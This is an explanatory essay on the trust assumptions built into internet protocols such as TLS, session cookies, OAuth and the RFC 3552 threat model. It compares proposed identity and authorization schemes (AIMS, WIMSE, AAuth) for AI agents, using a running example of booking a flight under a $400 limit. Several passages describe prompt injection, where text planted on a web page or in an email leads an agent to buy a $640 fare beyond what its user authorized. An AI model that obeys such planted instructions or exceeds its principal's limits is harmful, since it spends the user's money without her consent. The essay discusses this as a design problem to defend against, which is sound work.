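# Trust assumptions in internet protocols and whether they hold when software agents act for users

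## What internet protocols assume about the parties they connect

A protocol is a set of rules that define what a message may contain, which side sends first, and what each side does with the messages it receives. Programs written by people who have never met can work together if they follow the same protocol. The web uses HTTP, in which a browser requests a page and a server sends it. Other protocols carry email, look up the numerical address for a name such as example.com, or encrypt traffic between two machines. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, publishes most of these protocols in a numbered series of documents called RFCs ("requests for comments").

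Software that follows a protocol can check some facts about the party at the other end. A trust assumption is something the protocol takes to be true of that party without checking. Most of the internet's trust assumptions date from years when the party was either a person at a keyboard or a program that did the same thing every time it ran. AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a person or an organisation, are neither, and they now read mail, fill in forms and spend money over the same protocols. Engineers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that the existing standards suffice if people combine them properly. Others want a new protocol for granting agents authority, and still others think that no protocol can help once the agent sits inside the user's own device.

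### One secure web session

Suppose a woman buys an airline ticket herself, in a browser. She types the address of the airline's site, and the browser has to verify that the server responding is the airline's before it shows any page.

The server sends the browser a certificate, a small file that ties a domain name to a public key. The key's owner signs data with a matching secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for certificates, signs the file, and every browser comes with a list of the authorities its maker accepts. The browser checks the authority's signature, the domain name and the expiry date. Because anyone could copy the certificate, the server must also sign a record of the conversation so far, which only the holder of the secret key can do. Together, these checks prove that the server holds the secret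 key matching a public key that an accepted authority has tied to the name in the address bar. The checks rely on the authority having looked carefully before signing. They do not show whether the company behind the name is honest, or whether the user typed the name they meant.

Certificate authorities can make mistakes, and attackers can induce them. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) describes attackers who broke into the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and fed false answers to certificate authorities. The authorities then issued certificates for names that the attackers did not own. More false answers sent people's mail programs to the attackers' machine, sometimes for only an hour, which was long enough to collect passwords because mail programs constantly check for new messages. The fake machines passed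 every check and were, in the paper's words, "protocol-valid". Certificate Transparency is a partial remedy, which *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) cites as a way to reduce the power of such trusted third parties. It requires authorities to publish the certificates they issue so that outsiders can spot a wrong one, though only after it has been issued.

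The same opening exchange sets up the encrypted channel. Each side picks a secret random value and sends the other a number calculated from it. Each can then compute the same key from its own secret and the other side's number, but an eavesdropper who recorded both numbers cannot feasibly do so. The server's signature covers these numbers, so an attacker in the middle cannot substitute his own. From then on, both sides encrypt everything and attach a check value that exposes any alteration. This protocol is Transport Layer Security (TLS), the "s" in "https". According to the current specification, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), its purpose is to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery.

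The protection stops at the endpoints, the devices or programs at either end of the connection, where messages are readable. The HTTP standard that the IETF published in June 2022 counts a connection as "secured" when the client has authenticated the server and the traffic is confidential and intact. It does not require the client to be identified. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) compares this kind of arrangement to a phone call without caller ID, in which the caller can be fairly certain whom she has reached but the person who answers does not know who is calling. At this stage, then, the airline has a private connection to a client it has not identified.

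A site usually identifies a user by her login. Her password shows that whoever sent it knows it, and the site assumes that only she does. Rescorla and Korver warned that eavesdroppers could capture a password off the network and replay it. TLS now largely prevents this, but a fake site or a malicious program on her computer can still collect what she types. Many sites therefore also ask for a code sent to her phone or for a passkey, a key pair that her device holds and uses only at the site it was created for. Either one gives the site better evidence that her device took part in the login, but doesn't show what she wants to do next.

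HTTP is stateless, which means a server must be able to understand each request without reference to earlier ones. To recognize the user after she logs in, the site generates a long random string, records that it belongs to her account, and sends it to her browser as a session cookie. The browser returns the cookie with every later request. The cookie is a credential, which is data that a party presents to prove who it is or what it may do. A credential that works for whoever holds it, as this one does, is called a bearer token. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use an account at another service without sharing a password, often relies on bearer tokens too. The cookie proves only that the sender has the string. The site assumes that the sender is the browser she logged in with and that she caused the request. Someone who copies the cookie can therefore use her account without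 learning her password.

When she clicks "buy", the airline receives a request with a valid cookie and a card number. Rescorla and Korver distinguish unauthorized usage, by people who have no permission, from inappropriate usage, where a permitted user does something the rules forbid, such as mailing a file above the size limit. As far as the airline's software can tell, a request for a ticket she does not want is neither, because she has an account and the site exists to sell tickets. If she disputes the purchase later, the airline may be certain that it dealt with her and still be unable to prove it to her bank, a problem Rescorla and Korver discuss under non-repudiation.

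### The threat model of 2003 and the attempt to widen it

RFC 3552, by Rescorla and Korver, contains the internet's standard threat model, a statement of what designers suppose an attacker can and cannot do. In this model, the attacker has almost complete control of the network between the endpoints. He can read any packet, and he can remove, change or forge packets without detection. But designers can assume that no attacker has compromised the "end-systems", the machines that are exchanging messages.

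Rescorla and Korver made this assumption for a practical reason. They wrote that protecting an exchange when one end has been compromised is "extraordinarily difficult", though good design can at least limit the damage. They never claimed that computers were safe. This division of labour worked rather well. Protocol designers secured the connection while other people dealt with the security of the machines, and by 2020 most traffic on many networks was encrypted.

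That success helped make the model look dated, because attackers who can no longer read the traffic target the places where it is still readable. In *We're gonna need a bigger threat model*, Farrell (2019) argued that designers could no longer consider endpoints trustworthy in any general sense. In *Do we need an expanded Internet threat model?*, from an IETF meeting the same month, Trammel, Arkko and colleagues kept RFC 3552's assumption that the network is hostile but questioned its assumption that endpoints are sound. They proposed that designers assume an application "may itself be working for an adversary".

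Most of the cases that Arkko and Farrell collected did not involve break-ins. An antivirus company passed its customers' browsing histories to a subsidiary, which sold them. Some VPN providers misstated which countries their servers were in. Some mail services used the content of messages for advertising, after TLS had protected those messages on their way to the mail server. In each of these cases, the endpoint worked as its owner intended, but the owner's interests differed from the user's. Arkko and Farrell therefore distinguished the "real ends" of a conversation, such as two people writing to each other, from the machines that happen to terminate a connection along the way, such as a mail server that can read a message but is not its intended recipient.

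The proposed wordings differ on how far to take the argument, and the difference is important for agents. Under the replacement sentence in the *Additions*, designers would assume that "the end-system", now in the singular, is uncompromised, and then limit the damage when other parties are compromised or act against its interests. This limits trust to the user's own machine. A year later, in *Internet Threat Model Guidance*, Arkko and Farrell (2021) dropped that exception. They advised designers to treat every component as potentially untrustworthy, including the user's own devices, and to regard any information they pass to another party as published.

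None of this became a standard. Arkko and Farrell's draft, *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (2021), expired that August. Thomson (2020), in a mailing-list reply headed *New Version Notification for draft-arkko-farrell-arch-model-t-redux-00.txt*, had liked most of its principles but found it "something of a grab-bag" and had trouble with the level at which it was pitched. An earlier rewrite of the guidelines by Nir and Westerlund (2016), also titled *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, had lapsed too. These expiries may mean little, since IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them. Arkko and Farrell recognized that any change to RFC 3552 has to be brief, because every protocol author is supposed to use it and few have much time for it.

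Two later RFCs amend RFC 3552 (2003), according to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* page, but neither changes its assumption about endpoints. One retires old versions of TLS, and the other concerns the temporary numbers that protocols generate. An IETF draft (2025) on how specifications should provide for AI agents still uses RFC 3552 as its threat model. It would put attacks specific to agents in a separate "agent considerations" section and leave the security section unchanged.

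### Why a browser is a "user agent"

Web engineers had a partial answer to the problem of divergent interests that predates the threat model. They put a program at the user's end to act in the user's interest, and called it the "user agent". In a message to the HTML working group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), Masinter urged colleagues to settle on the definition in the consortium's architecture document, "a piece of software acting on behalf of a person".

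A web browser is a user agent, meaning software that acts for its user. It runs each site's code in a confined space with limited access. *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020), a statement of the Internet Architecture Board, describes the alternative, in which each service would give the user its own program with full access to her computer, and she would have to trust every site completely just to look at it. W3C's *User Agents*, published by the consortium's architecture group in October 2026, says a user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Loyalty means putting the user's interests above those of the company that made the software. The group counts generative AI systems as user agents when they navigate websites or act on them for someone.

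No court enforces these duties. The note does not carry the consortium's endorsement, and it leaves the duties to be worked out in discussion and in other standards. Nottingham concedes that a handful of browsers represent their many users imperfectly. The EFF, a digital rights group, says more bluntly that browsers have sometimes put the interests of their monopolist makers first. Still, an ordinary browser can work against its user only in limited ways. It may leak her habits to an advertiser, but it does not usually make decisions for her, such as which flight to book.

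### Five trust assumptions

The session and the threat model between them rest on assumptions that mostly go unstated. Five matter here.

1. The endpoint is sound. TLS delivers a message intact to a program that can then do anything at all with it. End-to-end encrypted messaging, under which only the communicating endpoints can read a message, depends on this even more heavily.

2. The client does what its user wants. A server receives requests and has no view of intentions. When a browser submits a form, the service supposes that the user filled it in and meant it.

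3. Whoever holds a credential has the authority to use it. This is how a session cookie works, and it makes theft of the cookie as good as theft of the account.

4. A human is present at decisive moments, such as logging in, granting a permission or paying. HTTP itself requires no such thing. The IETF's standard lists light bulbs and web crawlers among user agents, notes that no person need be there when a request goes out, and allows settings chosen in advance to count as confirmation. The assumption lives in the login pages, permission prompts and payment forms that people have built on top.

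5. Those who share warnings are known and accountable. This one lies outside the session, but the session's safety depends on it. A forged certificate does harm until somebody notices it and tells others, and defenders pass one another information of this kind, known as threat intelligence, about attacks, attackers and software flaws. A company that blocks an address on someone else's word needs to know whose word it is.

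All five assumptions have failed before, and the internet has kept working. Thieves steal cookies, and children press "buy" on their parents' tablets. But the first three have typically failed only because of a criminal, a dishonest vendor or a bug. Whether that stays true when agents act for users depends on how the agents work.

### What an agent does, and a flight to book

Definitions of an AI agent vary more in wording than in substance. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, require an agent to perceive, decide and act autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (April 2026) stresses that agents carry out multi-step tasks across several systems without continuous human oversight. A web crawler also runs unattended, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote beforehand,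 whereas an agent's model chooses the next step during the task.

An agent runs as a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a text containing the user's instruction, standing instructions from the developer, and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model outputs either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search for flights to a given city on a given date. The model has no network connection of its own, so the program runs the tool, with whatever credentials the program holds, and adds the result to the text. The program then sends the longer text back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives an answer or the program halts it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common connector between models and outside software. Du and colleagues list "externalized security" among its weaknesses, meaning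 that much of the protection has to come from outside the protocol.

Because of the loop, the model receives instructions and results in the same stream of text. A web page or an email can contain a sentence that reads like an order, and the model may follow it. When somebody plants such text for an agent to follow, it is called prompt injection. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists prompt injection and small errors that compound over many steps among the ways an agent comes to take consequential actions outside its intended scope. The forum adds that the exposure grows as agents gain more tools and draw on more outside data.

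RFC 3552 has no obvious place for an agent that obeys an instruction planted by an attacker. In the ordinary sense, an endpoint is compromised when an attacker has broken into it. This agent is running exactly the code its maker shipped, on a machine nobody has broken into, yet it does what the attacker wants. It is also on the user's side of the connection, which the milder revision of 2020 would have continued to trust.

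The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an action is taken. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) observe that the human remains the principal while software increasingly becomes the actor, and that authenticating a user or device is no longer enough. One also has to ask which agent is acting, for whom, what exactly that person authorized, and for how long. They worry less about machines with intentions of their own than about people giving capable systems increasingly consequential permissions.

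Suppose the woman with the airline ticket now tells an agent to book a flight to Denver for a conference in March, for at most $400. She has connected it to her mail, calendar and payment card. The agent finds the conference location in her emailed invitation and checks her calendar for free days. It visits several fare sites, one of which may be a fraud that another company has already warned others about. It may hand part of the search to a travel company's agent. At the airline's site, it logs in as her or uses a session she opened earlier. If the airline emails a one-time code, the agent can read that too. It then submits her card number, though it may ask her first, depending on how its maker designed it and which settings she chose.

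The $400 figure appears only in the text the model reads, not in the session cookie or the card number. If the agent buys a $640 fare because it misread a page or followed instructions on one, the airline receives a request over a secure connection with a valid cookie and a good card, just as it did when the user clicked the button herself.

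## The view that existing standards suffice if they are combined properly

Some of the engineers who maintain the internet's identity standards consider it bad practice for an agent to book a flight with the user's own session cookie, and they think the remedy is already known. In their view, the agent should have its own identity and carry a permission that the user granted for this kind of job. Companies have run their internal software roughly this way for years.

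Engineers call such software a workload, which the charter of WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, defines as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose" (*Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*). *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for treating agents as workloads. Its six authors are engineers at firms that include Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the login company Okta. They published their last version on 6 July 2026, and by September WIMSE had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. AIMS stands for Agent Identity Management System, the draft's name for everything an organisation needs to identify its agents and control what they may do.

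In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo concedes that agents differ from older workloads. An agent decides during the task which tools to call, routinely crosses between organisations, and may exist for only a few seconds. But he thinks the service receiving its requests still has to establish the same facts as before. In his view, existing standards can do this, and the remaining problem is combining them, which he calls an "assembly gap".

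There is a good security argument for reusing existing standards, which is that a new protocol would start without the experience gained from OAuth. Attackers have been finding holes in OAuth since its current version appeared in 2012, and the remedies fill a separate IETF document of best practices. At the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), an online meeting in June, Campbell, another of the authors, warned that OAuth looks simple but hides many such edge cases. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) found that much of the debate at the IETF's San Francisco meeting "wasn't particularly new", though she added that some of the old problems were never adequately solved.

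### How the agent gets permission

OAuth's main procedure is the authorization-code flow. It involves the user's browser, the agent, and the airline's authorization server, which asks customers for consent and issues tokens.

1. The agent sends the woman's browser to the authorization server. The request contains the agent's identifier, the address to which the browser should return, and a scope, which is a label for the kinds of action the agent wants to perform, such as "flights:book". It also contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of a random secret that the agent has just generated.
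2. She logs in to the airline, preferably with a passkey. The agent takes no part in this and never receives her password.
3. The server shows her which agent is asking and what it wants to do, and she approves.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent's address with a short-lived authorization code.
5. The agent connects to the server directly, authenticates itself, and hands over the code and the random secret. The server checks the secret against the hash from step 1 and returns an access token.
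6. The agent sends this token with each request to the booking system, which checks that the token is genuine, current and wide enough in scope.

Using a code keeps the access token out of the browser. In step 4, the server sends the code through the browser as part of a web address, and web addresses end up in histories and log files. A thief who finds the code there cannot redeem it without the agent's credentials and the random secret.

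The token is much better than a shared cookie because it covers only the scope the user approved, it expires, and she can cancel the agent's access without changing her password.

In step 3 the server has to show her some information about the agent. Developers traditionally registered each program with each service in advance, which is unworkable if any agent may contact any airline. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document*, an IETF draft by Parecki and Smith, instead makes the agent's identifier a web address. The airline fetches a file from that address containing the agent's name, the return addresses it may use, and other details. The same certificates that browsers rely on let the airline confirm which domain publishes the agent, but not whether the publisher is honest, so the airline still needs a policy on publishers it doesn't know. FusionAuth, which sells login software, has shipped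 support for these documents in a release aimed at AI agents.

### Giving a running program an identity

Step 5 requires the agent to authenticate itself, and most of AIMS concerns how. The components form a stack in which each layer depends on the ones below.

The bottom layer is an identifier. WIMSE gives every workload a name that is unique within a trust domain, the set of systems whose identities one authority issues and vouches for. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an older scheme of the same kind that many companies already use. A SPIFFE name might be "spiffe://assistant.example/agent/7f3a", where "assistant.example" is the trust domain. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one such name, so that permissions and audit records refer to the same agent for as long as it exists.

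Anybody can type a name, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the name to a public key. This may be a certificate like a website's or a signed token. Before issuing it, the organisation's identity system can examine the machine the agent runs on and check whether its software is what the operator installed. The credential is short-lived, and the system renews it automatically after another check, so a stolen copy soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft. The organisation can use these checks to verify the program and the machine, but not to find out what the model has just read on a fraudulent fare site.

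The agent then uses its credential to authenticate. In mutual TLS, the agent presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, as the server does in any secure web session. This works when the two programs are directly connected. But large sites often put a proxy in front of their systems, which ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one to the system behind it. The booking system is then securely connected to the proxy, not the agent, and must rely on the proxy to identify the agent.

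A signature on the request itself can still be checked after the request passes through a proxy. The agent uses its secret key to sign the HTTP method, the address, a hash of the request's contents and its own identity token. Alternatively, it attaches a short signed statement called a workload proof token. Either method lets the recipient check that the sender holds the secret key tied to its credential, which is called proof of possession. Unlike with mutual TLS, someone who obtains a copy of a signed request can try to send it again or to a different service. The recipient therefore has to reject signatures that are too old, already used or meant for another service.

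All this is routine inside one company, but it gets harder when a platform hosts thousands of agents that come and go and need other companies' services. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft by an Anthropic engineer, adapts AIMS to that case. A service decides once to trust the platform. The platform then signs a statement naming the individual agent, and the agent exchanges the statement for an access token, even if the service has never encountered that agent before. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic now supports this in beta. The grant couldn't be used to book the woman's flight, because the current version (Carleton and Campbell, 2026) covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves access on behalf of a user to other mechanisms.

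### Keeping credentials away from the model

Kasselman and colleagues say that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials or those its tools need. The agent loop makes this practical because the program that runs the tools can add the access token after the model has finished writing, and keep it out of the text that goes back to the model. A malicious page therefore can't get the token by instructing the model to paste it into a web form, because the model doesn't have it.

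This rule is sound, but its effect is limited. The same page might still lead the model to request the $640 fare, and the program would attach a valid token to the request. The rule is also hard to follow if the agent reads her mail, because an emailed one-time login code is a credential too. OAuth avoids this leak as long as she logs in herself.

The paper also calls static API keys an "antipattern". An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a developer, whose program sends it with every request. It is a bearer token and does not identify the agent that sent it. It typically stays valid for a long time, and people put off replacing it because they have to update every program that has a copy.

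Developers use API keys anyway. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Of these, 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth. Those percentages describe published code, much of which may have few users, so they are a poor guide to how most agent traffic authenticates. But they support Lombardo's diagnosis, since OAuth was available to all of these developers and few chose it.

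### A token that names both parties

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues wrote in 2020, lets a program swap one token for another that better suits the next step. The agent can send an authorization server a token that represents the woman and a second token that represents itself. The server returns a new token that contains both identities. For the flight, its contents might be:

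```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://booking.airline.example",
  "exp": 1796137200,
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/agent/7f3a"
  }
}
```

The "iss" field names the authorization server that issued and signed the token, "aud" names the system that should accept it, and "exp" gives the time it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "sub" (subject) field identifies the customer, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent. Because the token is signed, the agent cannot change any of these fields.

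RFC 8693 calls this arrangement delegation, which means that the agent acts under the user's authority but remains identifiable as a separate party. If the server left out "act" and any other mention of the agent, the result would be impersonation, and the airline would be unable to tell the agent from the user, as it was with the cookie.

Kasselman and colleagues specify what a service must record when it receives such a request. The airline's log would show that agent 7f3a, acting for customer 48213, asked the booking system for a certain fare at a certain time, and that the system allowed it. It would also include a transaction number, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access. The log would have to be tamper-evident. With the cookie, the log would have shown the customer herself buying the ticket. If she disputes the purchase, the airline can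 now show that she authorised this agent and that the agent placed the order, but it still has no record that she set a limit of $400.

OAuth could carry the limit, too. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets a program ask for a structured permission instead of a bare scope. An airline could define one with fields for the route, the dates and the maximum price. The woman would see "$400" on the approval page, the authorization server would write it into the token, and the booking system would refuse a $640 fare regardless of what the agent had read. The existing standards can therefore stop the overspending if the airline builds the check and somebody puts the right number in the request.

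Engineers have not agreed on which field should hold the agent's name. AIMS puts it in "client_id", which OAuth has always used for the program that requests a token. Raut's *Transaction Tokens for Agents*, one of the follow-up drafts that Lombardo lists, uses "act". Lane's *Week of August 1* (2026) describes people writing "act" fields by hand because their teams had products to ship. Either field works, but an airline that checks only one will miss agents named in the other.

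After the booking system accepts the access token, it may need a pricing program, a seating program and a payment program to complete the purchase. Passing the access token to all of them is risky, because it could end up in a log or crash report and is also valid for other bookings. Instead, the booking system exchanges it for a transaction token tied to this purchase, including the amount. Someone who steals the transaction token cannot use it to buy a second ticket or raise the price. However, if the agent requested the wrong fare, the transaction token will still contain that fare.

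AIMS also has a layer for responding to changed circumstances. Through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation standard, one system can notify others that a user has ended a session or that someone may be replaying a token. Systems that receive the notice must stop relying on any permission it cancels, including cached copies.

### Tying the token to a key

The token above is still a bearer token, like the cookie. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) fixes this with a mechanism called DPoP.

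The agent generates a key pair. When it redeems the authorization code, it includes a signed message, called a proof, that contains the public key. The authorization server puts a hash of that key in the access token. The agent then signs a new proof for every request, containing the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The airline verifies the signature and checks that the key in the proof matches the hash in the token, and that the proof is recent and belongs to this request.

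A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot make a proof without the secret key. If he has also copied a proof, it works only briefly and only for the same method and address, and the airline can reject a proof whose number it has already seen. DPoP therefore checks that whoever presents a token also holds its key, instead of relying on the old assumption that whoever holds a credential has the authority to use it.

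A DPoP proof does not cover the contents of the request, including the fare, whereas the signed requests in AIMS can cover them. Kasselman and colleagues do not mention DPoP and use WIMSE's mechanisms for the same purpose. No proof of possession helps when the agent itself is misled, because the agent has the key and will sign a bad purchase.

### What is still missing

Some of the standards that this view would combine are still unfinished. Lombardo writes that every component is a finished RFC, a mature IETF draft or an OpenID specification already in use. But eleven of the July version's normative references, which an implementer needs, were unfinished IETF drafts. These included transaction tokens, client ID metadata documents and all five of the WIMSE specifications. One was an individual proposal in its second version. API Evangelist, a site that follows programming interfaces, notes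 that no WIMSE document has yet become an RFC. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth group spent part of September examining whether some of its own long-standing assumptions still hold. Unfinished drafts can be finished, so none of this refutes the case for combining existing standards.

Even engineers who support the proposal find its explanation of how to combine the standards unclear. At the June meeting Sheffer, a co-author of several WIMSE drafts, gave it "a definite yes". According to the IETF notes, he also said that the proposal felt like a "shopping list of standards" and did not explain whether the WIMSE and OAuth parts could each work alone. This seems to me the most telling criticism, because the proposal's whole contribution is to explain how the parts fit together.

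According to the IETF notes from the July meeting in Vienna, one participant opposed adopting the draft because it blurred the definitions of agent and workload, and another doubted that all agents are workloads. That doubt is reasonable for an assistant on someone's laptop, which may have no operator to inspect the machine and issue short-lived credentials. The early adopters are all large platforms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let customers' workloads log in without API keys, which Lombardo counts as the AIMS model in practice. Richer, who co-chairs WIMSE, pointed out in Vienna that the three implementations differ.

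Another difficulty is that the agent and the airline belong to different trust domains. The airline can verify agent 7f3a's credential only if it knows which keys "assistant.example" uses and has decided to accept them. In a draft OAuth procedure for crossing between domains, the agent exchanges a token from its home server for a signed grant, which it presents to the airline's server. This works best when both sides already trust the same identity provider, as the services a company buys for its staff often do. A traveller and an airline may not share one. In Vienna, Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho proposed a way for services to look up a trust domain's keys, but a service would still have to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar domain.

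The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, had drawn a similar boundary in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025). According to the paper, current standards work well for agents within a single trust domain while the user is available to approve actions. It identifies unsolved problems where agents work unattended across organisations, where one agent passes a task to another, and where people receive so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that the approval protocol they recommend fits poorly when an agent needs consent halfway through a task.

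The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also favours building on existing identity work. In a February 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre proposed to demonstrate OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE with agents, and asked the public how to identify agents and limit the damage from prompt injection. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of non-binding NIST blog posts in August on why agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued it in October.

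The hardest gap to close is between what the woman said and what the agent requests. Kasselman and colleagues call her instruction the agent's "mission" and expect a planning step to turn it into specific permissions, but they declare that step out of scope. South, Marro and colleagues had already addressed it in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect with three linked tokens: one to identify the user, one to identify the agent, and a delegation token to state what the user lets the agent do. Because natural language is ambiguous, a model would translate the user's plain-language limits into structured rules that the user could review and a service could enforce. If the model drops the woman's $400 limit and she approves the rules without noticing, every later check will succeed.

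Supporters of new protocols such as AAuth think that gaps like this one call for a different design. OAuth may also not cover the airline ticket at all. It protects the interfaces that services build for programs, and the OpenID Foundation's contributors acknowledged that an agent operating a web browser can bypass them. If the airline offers no such interface, the agent will use the ordinary website with her cookie.

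## The view that agents need a new authorization protocol

Dick Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 specification that the IETF published in 2012, and he now thinks agents need a different protocol. *Agent Auth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) described the idea in January as "exploratory", and by September the draft had grown to 164 pages. The current draft, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), would give each agent its own identity, make it sign every request, and let users choose a server that decides what their agents may do.

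An agent looking for a fare to Denver learns which airlines to contact during the task, and it may need a decision from the user long after she has closed her browser. Hardt argues that OAuth's assumptions suit programs whose developers know beforehand which services the programs will call, and that extending OAuth for agents would mean replacing those assumptions. In the draft *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), engineers at China Mobile, Huawei and the Chinese domain registry CNNIC, also report "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth and the ways people want to use agents.

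### The charges against OAuth

In an appendix titled "Why Not Extend OAuth?", Hardt first notes that each OAuth server issues its own identifier to a client, the program that asks for access. An identifier from Google doesn't work at GitHub. The program also has to register with each server beforehand, and the tokens it then receives are bearer tokens.

He also criticizes OAuth for what it leaves out. A service checks the tokens it receives but signs nothing, so nobody can prove which service asked for what. OAuth doesn't record the task the user set. The authorization server always belongs to the service, so the airline runs the page where the woman grants permission, a hotel runs another, and none is run on her behalf.

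Hardt's main example is the Model Context Protocol. Its designers adopted OAuth and immediately needed Dynamic Client Registration, an extension that lets a program register itself with a server. This removed the need for manual registration, but the agent still gets a different identifier at every server.

### How AAuth would book the flight

An AAuth agent has a name such as "aauth:7f3a@assistant.example". The part after the @ is the domain of its agent provider, typically the company that makes or runs it. The agent generates a key pair, and the provider signs an agent token that ties the public key to the name for up to about a day. The agent then signs the HTTP method, host and path of every request, and a service can require it to sign the contents too.

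Hardt calls the service a "resource" and defines five ways for it to decide whether to accept a request. Three of them involve a person server, which the user chooses to act for her. One of those three also involves an access server, which applies the service's own policy.

| Access mode | What the service learns | Who establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent provider |
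| Resource-managed (two-party) | Which customer the agent acts for | The service's own login |
| Person identity | Which customer the agent acts for | The person server |
| Person-server authorization (three-party) | The customer and the scope she approved | The person server |
| Federated authorization (four-party) | The customer and the verdict of the service's policy | The access server |

A service can use different modes for different operations. An airline, for example, might let any identified agent search fares but require more than identification before it sells a ticket. Agent identity is meant to replace API keys. In the resource-managed mode, a service can keep its existing OAuth system and wrap its tokens so that they work only with the agent's signature.

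Suppose the airline uses the three-party mode for bookings.

1. The agent asks the woman's person server for a person token for this airline. The first time, the server should ask her whether this agent may act there as her. The token contains a pseudonym that the server uses for her only at this airline, and it expires within an hour.
2. The agent presents the person token to the airline and requests the scope "flights:book". The airline returns a resource token, which it has signed. This contains the airline's address, her pseudonym, a fingerprint of the agent's key and the requested scope.
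3. The agent sends both tokens to the person server, along with a short justification if its developer has provided for one.
4. The person server checks the signatures and asks the woman for consent if it needs to. It must show the airline's description of the access separately from the agent's explanation. She can also send the agent a question and read its answer before she decides.
5. The person server issues an auth token for that airline, customer, scope and key, again for an hour at most.
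6. The agent signs the booking request and attaches the auth token. The airline checks both, applies its own rules and sells the ticket.

The airline needs no earlier relationship with the person server. It recognises a customer by the combination of server and pseudonym, so a thief who sets up his own person server appears as a different customer. The woman also appears as a new customer the first time, unless the airline makes her log in to connect her existing account.

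The airline doesn't learn the agent's name in this mode. Hardt removed the name in version 11 so that services could not favour or refuse particular companies' assistants, and so that customers would keep their history with the airline when they changed assistants. This makes the airline's record less detailed. An AAuth airline would log a pseudonym and the fingerprint of a key, whereas Kasselman and colleagues want the log to name agent 7f3a.

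In the four-party mode, the person server sends the resource token to the airline's access server, which issues the auth token. The access server may first require payment, or require the woman to log in once and confirm her person server. It also receives the agent token, which can include evidence about the software and the machine it runs on.

### Missions in plain language

Kasselman and colleagues treated how the user's instruction becomes specific permissions as out of scope. Hardt includes the instruction in the protocol but does not turn it into permissions. The agent proposes a "mission", a description of the task in ordinary language, which the woman or her person server can edit before approving. Hers might read: "Book a return flight to Denver for the conference in March. Spend no more than $400."

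The person server stores the approved text and computes a hash of it, which appears in the person, resource and auth tokens for the task. Anyone who holds the text can use the hash to confirm that nobody has swapped it. If the airline dropped the hash from its resource token, the person server would detect this, because the agent also sends the person token that the airline saw. When the work changes, the agent submits an update, which the server adds to a log if either the server or the woman accepts it. The mission normally ends when she accepts the agent's report that the work is finished.

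Missions put the $400 limit where the agent's model cannot overwrite it, but they don't guarantee that anyone will enforce it. The airline receives only the hash, so it cannot read the limit or refuse a $640 fare for exceeding it. The person server can read the limit, but it may not have the fare. If the resource token contains only "flights:book", the server could approve it and the agent could buy the $640 ticket.

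A companion draft, *AAuth Rich Resource Requests*, lets a service replace the bare scope with a fuller description of the operation. If the airline's description included the fare, the person server could compare the signed $640 with the woman's $400 before issuing a token. The resource token is most useful here because an agent that has followed instructions on a fraudulent page might send a false justification, but it cannot alter a figure that the airline has signed.

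Hardt intends missions for questions of judgment, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, and deliberately does not make them a policy language that a machine could check. Scopes and access servers handle questions with a mechanical answer, such as whether an agent has permission to read certain data. He points out that Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that could carry the $400 limit, require every client and service to agree on the structure of each permission, which works for one company's interface but becomes unmanageable across thousands. By his account, User-Managed Access, an earlier standard for sharing data between organisations, stalled because the parties could not agree on what permissions meant.

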